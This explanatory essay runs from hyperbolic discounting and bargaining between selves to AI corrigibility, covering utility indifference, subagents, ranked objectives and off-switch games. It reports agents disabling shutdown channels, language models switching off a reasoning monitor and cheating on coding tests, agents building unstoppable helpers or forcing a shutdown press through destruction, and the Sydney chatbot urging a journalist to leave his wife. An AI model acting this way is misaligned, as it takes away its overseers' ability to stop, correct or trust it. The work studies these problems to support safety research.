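The number *k* sets how steeply value falls. Suppose Clara has a *k* of 1 per day and can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13. (Most people are far more patient than this about money, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

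| Day on which Clara compares them | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 25 |

Until day 8 Clara intends to wait for the 100, but on day 10 she takes the 50, although she has learned nothing in between. Her preference reverses because delaying an immediate reward by one day halves its value to her, while adding a day to a ten-day wait reduces the value by only about 8%.

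### Bargaining between selves

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz treated a person over time as a series of individuals who want different things, and described two ways an earlier individual can respond to this problem. The first is *precommitment*, making it impossible for a later self to change the plan or attaching a penalty to doing so. On day 0 Clara values the 100 at 7.1 and the 50 at 4.5, so she would give up as much as 2.6 to make the 50 unavailable.

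The second is to choose the best plan that she will carry out. Suppose that on day 0 someone offers Clara a binding deal that replaces her later choice with 60 on day 11. This is worth 60/12 = 5 to her. She should accept if she can't precommit, because otherwise she will take the 50.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks the selves can also bargain. *Breakdown of will* (Ainslie, 2001) describes a person as a population of competing interests, held together by choices that serve as precedents. His *Recursive Self-Prediction* compares a run of similar choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any one round but all do better if they keep cooperating. Clara's successive selves never meet, but each can see what the earlier ones did. If Clara gives in today, she has less reason to expect that she will hold out tomorrow.

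Suppose she now faces the same choice every day, between 50 at once and 100 three days later. If she considers today's choice alone, she takes the 50, because the delayed 100 is worth only 25 to her now. But if she believes that she will choose the same way on each of the next 14 days as she does today, she compares fifteen immediate rewards, worth 165.9 to her today, with fifteen delayed ones, worth 166.2, and so she waits. If she grouped only fourteen choices, she would take the 50. Under the standard model, the number of choices she grouped would make no difference. Ainslie thinks that people experience the extra motivation from grouping choices as willpower, and in *"Eyes open" self-control* he argues that it explains how they control themselves without precommitment.

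All fifteen selves gain from the bargain, counting only what each still has to look forward to. The first gains very little, but the later ones also receive the rewards that their predecessors waited for. On the last day, Clara's own choice is worth 25 to her and the three rewards already on their way are worth 183, for a total of 208, compared with 50 if every self had given in. The economists Caliendo and Findley report a similar threshold. With enough selves, following the earliest self's preferred plan may leave them all better off than they would be in conflict. In some applications, three selves are enough.

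However, Clara's favorite plan on the first day would be to take the 50 that day and the next, and start waiting later in the week. On the second day she will want the same exception again. So the bargain needs a rule that applies to whichever self is choosing. Ainslie warns in *A Selectionist View of the Ego* that such rules lead to compulsive side effects. If every exception counts as a precedent, Clara may refuse the 50 even on a day when she needs it for medicine.

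### Who is corrigible to whom

Some pigeons can precommit. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), Ainslie gave pigeons a little food at once if they pecked a key, and more food after a delay if they didn't. Most pecked on more than 95% of trials. He then added a key of another colour, which the pigeons could peck earlier to prevent the tempting choice from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked it, and they left it alone when pecking it didn't prevent the choice.

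In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to test precommitment in people. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had picked. 202 of them (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group. This comparison includes the people who turned the account down, so the difference isn't just due to keen savers choosing it.

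Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens without steering towards them, and he tells the crew to ignore any orders he gives while the Sirens sing. The tied Odysseus isn't corrigible to his earlier self, because he struggles and only the rope holds him. Soares and colleagues raised the same objection to a machine that would resist correction if it could. The crew is corrigible to the earlier Odysseus, but only by disobeying the present one. So whether the crew accepts correction from its principal depends on which Odysseus is the principal.

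Clara comes closer to corrigibility when she keeps her rule, because she could take the 50 and doesn't. But she keeps it because enough later choices depend on it. With fourteen choices at stake instead of fifteen, she breaks it.

The earlier self doesn't obviously deserve authority. In the first example, where Clara chooses only once, binding her on day 10 leaves her with something worth 25 to her instead of 50, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. A later self may also know more. The Philippine bank released money early to clients who could document an emergency, for instance with a hospital bill. This let the later self overrule the earlier one, but only if she could show that her circumstances had changed and not just her wishes.

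The bank had to judge this because the two selves can't settle it with each other. By the time the later self objects, the earlier one no longer exists and can't change her mind. The later self can cancel the plan or obey it, but the two can't be corrigible to each other as two chefs could.

### Therapy with parts

Some inner conflicts involve opposing motives at the same moment, as when a person wants to speak up in a meeting but is afraid to. *Internal family systems* is a form of psychotherapy that views such a conflict as a dispute between inner parts, each with its own history, motives and fears. Therapists have used it for about 40 years.

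*Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which some parts of a person, called exiles, carry shame and painful memories. Other parts protect the person from them, often in harmful ways. For example, constant self-criticism may be an attempt to keep other people's criticism away. The person also has a "Self", distinct from the parts, which is a core awareness marked by qualities such as compassion and curiosity.

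Treatment has two phases. In the first, "unblending", the patient picks a feeling, thought or bodily sensation and notices their own attitude towards it. If the attitude is irritation, another part is present, so the patient turns to that part and notices their attitude towards it. The patient repeats this until they can regard the parts with compassion. In the second phase, "unburdening", the patient revisits painful memories with the exile, while keeping control of the process.

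If we take the model literally, the parts end up corrigible to the Self. The therapy isn't meant to suppress or delete any of them. They give way because the Self has understood what they were trying to protect, not because they are restrained, as somebody tied to a mast is.

The best evidence for internal family systems therapy is less impressive than the early results. In a pilot study by Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues, 12 of the 13 people with post-traumatic stress disorder who completed the treatment no longer met the criteria for the disorder, but the study had no control group. Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, randomly assigned 60 patients with the disorder to either a programme based on internal family systems or one called Nature-Based Stress Reduction. Both offered 16 weekly group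 sessions and eight individual ones. Symptoms fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Patients in the internal family systems programme attended more sessions, though, and were more satisfied with their group.

BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registration, *Program for Alleviating and Resolving Trauma and Stress 2*, describes the nature programme as an "attention placebo". It was meant to provide similar contact with a group and a counsellor without the work on parts. So the trial gives no evidence that the work on parts reduced symptoms, although with 30 patients in each group it could have missed a modest benefit. The IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone* calls clinical research on the method early-stage. It also states that the institute's partner foundation funded the trial and that the researchers worked independently.

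Even a better result wouldn't have shown that the parts exist. Imagining an inner critic with good intentions could make a person kinder to themselves whether or not anything in the brain corresponds to the critic, just as writing a letter to a dead parent may help someone grieve although the parent never reads it. Ally and colleagues found that PTSD symptoms fell most in patients who became more self-compassionate and better able to step back from their thoughts, but the questionnaires that measured these changes would give the same scores for a mind without parts. The study also had no control group for its 30 patients, so it is uncertain whether the therapy caused the improvement.

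### One theory for people and groups

We can ask the members of a family or a company what they want. Jan Kulveit wants a theory of *hierarchical agency* that would describe such groups and individual minds in the same terms. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), he says that game theory works well for agents at the same level, such as two people or two countries. He thinks we have nothing as good for the relation between a whole and its parts.

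Kulveit's essay sets three requirements for a theory of agents made of parts. First, parts and wholes must be the same kind of mathematical object, so that the theory works at any scale. A theory of voting fails this requirement if it takes in agents and produces a contract, because a contract can't be a voter at the next level up. Second, the theory must be rich enough to describe real situations in which the levels hold different beliefs, come into conflict or want things from each other, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. Third, the objects must represent goals and beliefs. Kulveit likes Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a formal way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, but finds them better suited to representing actions than goals.

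In the interview he says that markets come closest, because influence runs both ways between a market and its traders. But traders interact only through their bids, and the situation changes once they can make side deals. He also worries that weaker traders would be driven out, and he wants to describe people who sabotage themselves. The logarithmic pools of Lee, Kondor and Ngo meet the first requirement, since parts and wholes are both lists of probabilities. They have trouble meeting the second, because a pool cannot make its members more loyal.

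Kulveit's hardest example is a cult whose members approve of what they are doing and want what the cult wants. They have no conflict with it or with each other, yet he thinks they have lost some of their agency to it. Suppose a recruit used to spend 90% of weekends with her family and 10% with the group, and the cult wants the reverse. By her original standard, living as the cult wants gives her a welfare gap of −1.76. Once the cult has converted her, her preferred split matches the cult's and the gap is zero, so a measure that uses only her present goals would not detect a problem.

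The cult's members are about as corrigible to the whole as people can be. They accept correction without resisting or deceiving anyone, and the whole is free of conflict, but most of us would think they sacrifice too much for this. Kulveit contrasts the cult with a well-functioning family, whose members can do more because they belong to it. He hopes for something similar among his own desires, which include reducing the risks of AI, drinking good tea and spending time with his partner.

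Power can also shift too far towards the parts. Kulveit describes cancer as a part that breaks its contract with the body, though Filan wonders whether the tumour is instead a new whole. The whole also doesn't have to be stronger than its parts. When a commenter suggested that it matters most whether the agents at the top have the right goals, Kulveit gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but much less than its members.

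He also suspects that large organisations treat people well partly because they need them. States funded by oil or diamonds depend less on their citizens and, he argues, tend to be less democratic. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are both rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replied that countries that had good institutions before they became wealthy may develop differently, and that he was claiming only a tendency. If he is right, a corporation that moved most of its thinking from employees to AI systems would have less reason to treat the people who remained well.

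People with conflicting wishes are also hard to serve. Kulveit's example is Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, which told a journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife. Kulveit doesn't dispute the common view that this was a plain failure, but he points out that the journalist also wanted a good story, which Sydney gave him. An assistant that accepts correction from a person with conflicting wishes still has to decide which wish to treat as the correction, as Odysseus's crew did.

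### Whether the parts are only a metaphor

One commenter on Kulveit's essay thinks that a group of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind. The commenter says the idea has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, who have known about it since Minsky and mostly don't find it to be true. Filan isn't sure that he accepts the idea.

A more detailed form of the objection is that planning takes up most of the higher brain at once, so a person can plan for only one goal at a time. On this view, goals compete for attention, but a person can't pursue one while planning in the background to undermine it for the sake of another. Someone trying to save money reported a temptation to buy a pizza very quickly, before he could notice what it would cost. He may have learned that he doesn't get pizza when he hesitates, which would explain the urge to hurry without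 one part of him outwitting another. Ainslie's pigeons support this reading, since a pigeon can learn that an early peck leads to a bigger meal without any negotiation between its earlier and later selves.

Kulveit's best reply rests on Dennett's test for an agent, the intentional stance. Treating a cat as an agent lets us say "The cat is chasing the mouse", which is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. On this view, a part counts as an agent if treating it as one gives good predictions for little effort, and there is no further question of whether it really is one.

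This standard answers the objection that parts are only a metaphor, but inner parts may not meet it. One formula and one number are enough to predict every reversal in Clara's table, with no reference to two selves. The bargaining account is worth adding only if it predicts something more, for example that a single lapse weakens her resolve more than habit alone would explain. If inner parts don't meet the standard, they resemble Minsky's Grasp, and a person at peace with herself is little evidence about whether parts that could resist need to be corrigible.

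A company's employees are clearly agents, since they have their own plans and can mislead their employer or resign. The agency of the company as a whole is more doubtful. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too little to have complex values. If so, a large company may be a much simpler agent than any of its employees.

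## A corrigible agent that builds other agents

Unlike a company, whose employees already have their own goals, an AI system that writes software or trains models can decide what its helpers will pursue. It has good reason to make them corrigible to itself, since a helper that resists its instructions holds up the work. But this gives it no reason to make them corrigible to the people in charge of it. If those people switch the system off, its helpers may carry on, even though they never conflicted with it.

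### The 2015 requirements

Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility covers agents that build other agents. A corrigible agent must tolerate correction, avoid manipulation and deceit, and keep safety measures working. It must also preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so it may create only corrigible agents.

For their mathematical analysis, they turn this into five requirements on a utility function. It must give the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, no reason to prevent a press, and no reason to cause one. It must give the agent a reason to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

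One could try to meet the requirement on new agents by penalising the agent for building any without a shutdown button, but Soares and colleagues think such penalties generally fail. For example, if an agent would gain by deceiving its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of changing their beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

### Utility indifference

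An agent has no reason to cause or prevent a press of its shutdown button if shutting down is worth exactly as much to it as working, but this balance is hard to keep. For example, an agent that wins the lottery can suddenly achieve much more by working, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. *Utility indifference*, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, keeps the two values equal by adjusting the value of shutdown as the agent's prospects change.

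In Soares and colleagues' variation, *U*_N is the ordinary goal, *U*_S is a goal that rewards shutting down, and *a* is the agent's first action. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets *U*_N. After a press it gets *U*_S + *f*(*a*), where

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*]

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected from its work without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expected from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, namely what it would expect from its work without a press. It won't sacrifice any work to change the chance of a press, and it still shuts down after one, because by then *f* is fixed and only *U*_S depends on what it does.

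Unfortunately, the agent also won't sacrifice any work to make its helpers obey the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose its work is worth 10 with ordinary software. Software that safely stops the machinery after a press takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the value to 9.9. *U*_S gives 0 for a complete shutdown and −100 if the machinery keeps running.

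| Software for the machinery | Work if nobody presses | *U*_S after a press | Adjustment *f* | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. A harsher *U*_S wouldn't change this. If it gave −1,000,000 for runaway machinery, the adjustment would rise to 1,000,010 and the total would still be 10. Without the adjustment, and with an even chance that someone will press the button, the agent would expect 4.95 from the obedient software and −45 from the software that ignores the button, so it would choose the obedient software. But without the adjustment, it would also have a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

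For the same reason, the agent won't use any resources to repair a part that it needs only for shutting down. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes the aim as an AI that wants to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. The formula above doesn't achieve that. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and so, for example, take bad gambles.

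The formula also gives the agent a reason to build a device that presses the agent's button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that its programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve this, but they expect the problem of created agents to be harder.

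The requirement on new agents is difficult partly because it conflicts with the requirement to pursue the ordinary goal. Making machinery stoppable takes time, and Soares and colleagues don't know how much time the agent should spend on it. An agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Dropping the ordinary goal would be safer than dropping the requirement on new agents, but the agent could then meet every remaining requirement without doing anything useful.

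### Paperclips and staples

It can also be hard to say whether an agent has built a subagent. Imagine a machine that maximises paperclips, whose operators are almost certain to turn it into a staple maximiser later. It has money to invest in a paperclip company or a staple company. It could buy paperclip shares that it can never sell, or paperclip shares that it can later sell to buy staple shares.

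Suppose the machine builds a subagent to invest for it. Building one that will always pursue paperclips has the same effect as buying shares that the machine can't sell, while building a corrigible one is like keeping the right to sell. If a rule covers only subagents, the machine can get around it by buying unsellable shares itself, so the rule has to cover anything that limits what the machine can do after its goal changes.

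Two more options make the problem worse:

| Option | Paperclip value | Staple value |
|---|---|---|
| Buy paperclip shares for good | 100 | 0 |
| Keep the right to switch | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| Get slightly more paperclip shares, but destroy the staple company and most of the world | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| Cause similar destruction, but keep some choice afterwards | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

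An agent with the adjusted utility function acts as though nobody will change its goal. It therefore prefers 101 paperclips to 100, even though its operators will almost certainly want staples. Giving it a general preference for flexibility wouldn't help, because the last option leaves the widest range of results and is still a catastrophe.

The machine has to value staples from the start, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose it multiplies the staple value by a weight *w* and adds the result to the paperclip value. If it goes on making paperclips, keeping the right to switch is worth 100 and destroying the staple company is worth 101 − 1,000,000*w*, so any *w* above one in a million prevents the destruction. But if the staple maximiser would lose only 1,000, *w* has to be above one in a thousand. The operators might also choose a goal that nobody has thought of, so the machine would have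 to value every goal it might be given at least a little. Somebody would have to put all these goals on a common scale, and the machine would no longer pursue only its ordinary goal.

### Whether subagents belong in the definition

In *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), Hudson proposes removing created agents from the definition of corrigibility. He keeps only one of the 2015 requirements, that an agent not try to prevent its own shutdown. He counts a change of goal as a kind of shutdown because it amounts to replacing the agent with another.

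He thinks the other requirements are mostly desirable but separate. The requirement to pursue an ordinary goal only establishes that there is a goal to make corrigible. Once there is a channel for shutdown commands, an agent that doesn't resist them will shut down. The ban on causing a shutdown goes too far, because people would sometimes want an agent to get them to switch it off.

Hudson expected his view of created agents to be controversial. He agrees that it would be disastrous if a corrigible AI built an incorrigible one, but he thinks it would be comparably bad if the AI steered a huge asteroid into the Earth, launched a nuclear war or removed the oxygen from the atmosphere. He classes all of these as failures of *safe exploration*, in which an agent does something catastrophic or irreversible while pursuing its goal.

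This matters because a utility function can easily rank end states by how similar they are to the present and how easily the world could return to it. A world full of unstoppable machines would rank low. Hudson calls non-resistance "anti-natural", meaning that a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly capture it. He suggests writing the other safety properties into the agent's ordinary goal and looking for a special solution only for non-resistance. Narrowing the problem this way would make utility indifference and Thornley's shutdown proposal look more promising.

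This would work in the construction example. If the ordinary goal itself subtracts 5 for machinery that nobody can stop, the software that ignores the button is worth 5 and the obedient software is worth 9.9. The adjustment no longer cancels the penalty, because the penalty applies whether or not anybody presses the button. A large enough penalty for destroying most of the world would similarly save the staple company.

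But few jobs require an asteroid, while nearly any large job goes faster with helpers, so an agent will often have to decide how to build them. The ordinary goal is also the part that programmers expect to get wrong. They can correct most mistakes in it later if the agent doesn't resist, but a mistake about created agents may leave them with a helper that resists correction.

A general preference for low impact may not solve this problem, since an agent could get around attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting impact, by building a helper. Hudson doesn't claim to have a working alternative. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no AI safety researcher working on safe exploration, though he later added a note about one talk.

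### How an agent could rank manipulation

A commenter pointed out that the 2015 definition also forbids manipulation, which Hudson had left out. Hudson replied that he had used the paper's shorter list of requirements. In his view, safe exploration covers manipulation, because manipulating the programmers would have drastic and permanent effects. Someone then asked how anybody could tell from the physical state of the universe in a hundred years whether an AI had manipulated a person in 2032.

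This is a strong objection, because honest and dishonest histories can lead to very similar results. For example, a person may approve the same plan after a fair explanation or a misleading one. Hudson replied that if end states include the history that led to them, an agent can rank all histories with manipulation below all those without it. But designers don't know how to specify every kind of manipulation a superintelligent AI could think of.

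The commenter doubted that goals about history are unusual. It is probably easy to train an agent to collect apples in a grid world without ever coming within five squares of a flag. Trainers can also reward a robot for every backflip, although its final position doesn't show how many it has done. Hudson answered that a robot only has to learn some kinds of backflip, but a safe agent has to avoid every kind of manipulation.

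He seems right about this, but the answer weakens his original distinction. The distinction treats manipulation as difficult because it can take many forms, but so can unstoppable subagents. With the paperclip shares, for example, an agent can get the effect of building such a subagent without building anything we would normally call an agent.

The commenter also understood "anti-natural" differently, as describing a goal that requires an agent to think in ways that competence works against, such as thinking only locally. Training for competence tends to produce agents that track scarce resources and bottlenecks, because doing so is useful for so many tasks. Making helpers obey outsiders may also be anti-natural in this sense, since it usually requires effort that doesn't advance the agent's own task.

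Other commenters thought that even non-resistance might come more naturally than Hudson supposed. An agent trying to find out what people want could treat a shutdown command as evidence that it has made a mistake. One reply was that this works only if the right goal is among those the agent is considering. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

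Another commenter preferred an agent whose goal is to follow instructions. Its principal could tell it not to manipulate anyone, and to report if it was waiting to seize power. But if the agent gives priority to earlier instructions, a later instruction can't change that, and an agent that was waiting to seize power might lie. The two sides eventually agreed that an agent that follows instructions well enough would help its principal improve it further, but they still disagreed about how well it would have to follow them.

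### Ranked objectives

Nayebi keeps the requirement about created agents in his definition of corrigibility. He proves that no single reward signal can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every setting where the agent can shut down for a reward of zero, can replace its rewards with much larger ones, and can earn a reward in states that people consider catastrophic. His agent therefore has five separate scores, weighted to put safety before the task.

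For example, suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10, and the weights are 74 for deference, 43 for the off-switch, 42 for honesty, 41 for low impact and 1 for the task. Waiting for the human scores 1 for deference and acting without permission scores −1, which makes a difference of 148 after weighting. By acting without permission, the agent could gain at most 84 on honesty, 41 on low impact and 20 on the task, or 145 in total, so it waits. (It can't gain on the off-switch score, because in this model acting without permission disables the switch.)

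Nayebi extends this to several rounds of the off-switch game, in which a human can approve or stop what an agent proposes. Here the agent can also "spawn" other agents. To count as corrigible, it must spawn only agents that shut down on request, don't tamper with the off-switch, and follow the same rule about any agents they spawn.

To ensure this, Nayebi defines spawning so that every new agent inherits the five scores. His theorem therefore assumes what utility indifference fails to provide. The definition wouldn't cover a helper that the agent created in another way, for instance by writing ordinary software for heavy machinery. People would then have to rely on the human's approval and the penalty for large effects.

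Nayebi also allows for imperfect learning and planning. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a harmful side effect is at most proportional to the size of the errors. The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each further round, and α₄ the weight on low impact. The theorem requires the safety margin for low impact to exceed a quantity greater than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). That margin is less than α₄, so γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent must heavily discount the future. With γ that small, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round.

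The theorem also guarantees that people will do at least as well as if they had shut the agent down immediately. It requires the agent's expected task score in the worst safe situation to be at least as high as the best possible score in one round. As Nayebi defines these terms, only an agent that always gets the best possible score could meet this condition, and the formula would then allow no error.

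Finally, Nayebi considers an agent whose scores somebody has overwritten. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and no program can do that. An agent checking an arbitrary helper before switching it on faces the same limit. It can stick to designs it knows how to check, or it can check the helper's behaviour over a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that the fixed-step check is feasible, but it can't rule out misbehaviour after the last step it covers.

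### A right to refuse

At ICML in 2026, Hudson presented a method that starts by letting the agent refuse correction. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a 2025 account of the method, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. An agent that can refuse without losing anything has no reason to put any effort or resources into disabling the button or misleading the person who might press it.

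The method then removes the reason to refuse. Hudson scores each action by what the agent would expect to achieve under its original goal if it refused all updates, whether or not it really does refuse them. An agent that accepts updates gets a small bonus, δ:

Score = *Q*(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

*Q* is the expected long-run value under the original goal. The agent is myopic in that it picks the action with the highest score now, although the score takes the future into account.

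In Hudson's main example, an agent has to cross a tile to reach a target, and the tile may trigger a shutdown request. The agent can prevent such requests by first making a detour to a button. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour lowers that value by 1, the tile triggers a request 90% of the time, and δ is 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse | 10 | 10 |
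| Go straight and accept | 1 | 10.5 |
| Disable requests first and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable requests first and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

With the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If it couldn't refuse, it would disable the requests first. With the transformed goal, it also goes straight to the target but accepts requests to shut down. The method also avoids the problem with the coin toss, because an agent that refused the press that follows tails would still be left with tails. It therefore gains nothing by building the arm.

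Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until somebody requests an update, the agent does as well by its original goal as before. No other corrigible goal does better. The proofs require that the original goal assign no value to its own preservation, and that an action have the same consequences whichever goal the agent holds. The agent must also lose nothing by refusing an update, and lose at least a little by disabling the channel for updates. The agent might still prevent a shutdown as a side effect of its work.

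Hudson warns that whoever controls the designated channels for updating an agent could change its goal from one that benefits society to one that serves private interests.

He tested the method in two grid worlds and on language models. The first grid world resembled the example above, with requests on 90% of crossings, and he did 64 training runs for each method. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one test and 92% in another, while no other method reached 10%. Agents that had no option to refuse usually disabled the requests instead.

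In the second grid world, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them stop picking unripe fruit. A large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation. But agents trained with this reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for supervised fruit to trigger the update.

The language models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating. Another model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When Hudson told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. When he prompted them to pursue the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, even though they still cheated about 92% of the time and the monitor caught nearly all of it. Hudson expects training on such a goal to work more reliably than prompting,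 but he hasn't yet tested this on language models.

### What the transformed agent may build

None of these experiments allowed an agent to build another agent. Unless something is added to it, the transformation has the same weakness as utility indifference, because the agent scores its actions as though it would refuse to shut down. The construction agent would still score software that ignores the button at 10 and software that obeys it at 9.9.

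Hudson therefore lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates. When the agent calculates the scores, a helper that people can switch off is then no less useful than one they can't. He also adds to the original goal a penalty for creating any agent that isn't *recursively corrigible*, meaning that it is corrigible and has no reason to create agents that aren't. The penalty has to be larger than the difference in value between the best and worst actions. With a penalty of 1 in the construction example, the software that ignores the button would drop to 9, and the agent would write the obedient software.

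This penalty resembles the proposal in *Simplifying Corrigibility* to write the danger into the ordinary goal. But in that proposal, a general preference for reversible outcomes was meant to make it unnecessary to identify a class of forbidden actions, and the penalty requires identifying one. Hudson assumes that we already know which actions create agents that aren't recursively corrigible. He leaves a full definition for later, and suggests that in the short term these could be the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

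The forbidden set would not include buying paperclip shares that the machine can never sell, or writing an ordinary program that keeps heavy machinery running. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties also applies here. If an unstoppable helper would serve the agent's goal, the agent has a reason to look for a way to build one that the set doesn't include.

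## Several corrigible agents acting together

Even if designers solve these problems and every agent in a group is corrigible when it works alone, the group may still act without letting anyone stop it. A simple game between one robot and one human helps explain why.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot can take an action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot wants what the human wants, but doesn't know how much she would value the action.

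Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows the true value, she allows the action only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the robot waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to keep the switch working, while utility indifference only removes its reason to disable the switch.

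The result depends on the robot already wanting what the human wants, which Hudson calls a difficult open problem. It also depends on the human choosing well. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so in this example the robot should wait only if *e* is lower than its own chance of being wrong. That threshold is 0.4 here, and would be 0.05 if the robot were 95% sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

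The robot must also lose little by asking. In the first example, a robot that would lose more than 4 by asking would act at once. If the robot could learn what the human wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

Finally, the human has to know what the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

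| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best to allow the code only on the new system, and their average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, their average payoff is 1.75. So even an assistant that wants exactly what she wants should sometimes act without asking her.

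If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and their average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without loss. But limited communication can make the assistant defer less than it would with no communication.

### Two agents and one manager

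Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to several agents and focus on the case of two. Each agent has its own action. Both decide at the same time, without communicating, whether to act, wait or switch off. The true payoff is the same for everyone: *u₁* if only the first agent's action goes ahead, *u₂* if only the second's does, some function *f*(*u₁*, *u₂*) if both do, and 0 if neither does. The agents may hold different beliefs about *u₁* and *u₂*, and each knows what the other believes.

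The human knows the true values and decides for any agent that waits. If both agents wait, she can choose among all four results. If one has already acted, she can decide only whether the other acts too.

She sometimes chooses badly, mostly when little is at stake. Her probability of picking an option worth *v* is proportional to *e*^(*v*/β), where β measures how error-prone she is. When β is 1, she allows a single action worth 1 about 73% of the time and one worth 3 about 95%.

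Suppose a lone agent's belief about the value of its action is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that waiting is best exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if it expects more than that and switches itself off if it expects less.

The paper calls an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. The definition for groups uses the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent would do at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. The definition counts only equilibria in which no agent chooses at random.

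In their example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign and can launch it, ask the marketing manager or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they divide a budget 40/60, so together they are worth 0.4*u₁* + 0.6*u₂*. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the manager's β is 1. The first number in each cell is what the first agent expects, and the second is what the second agent expects:

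| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
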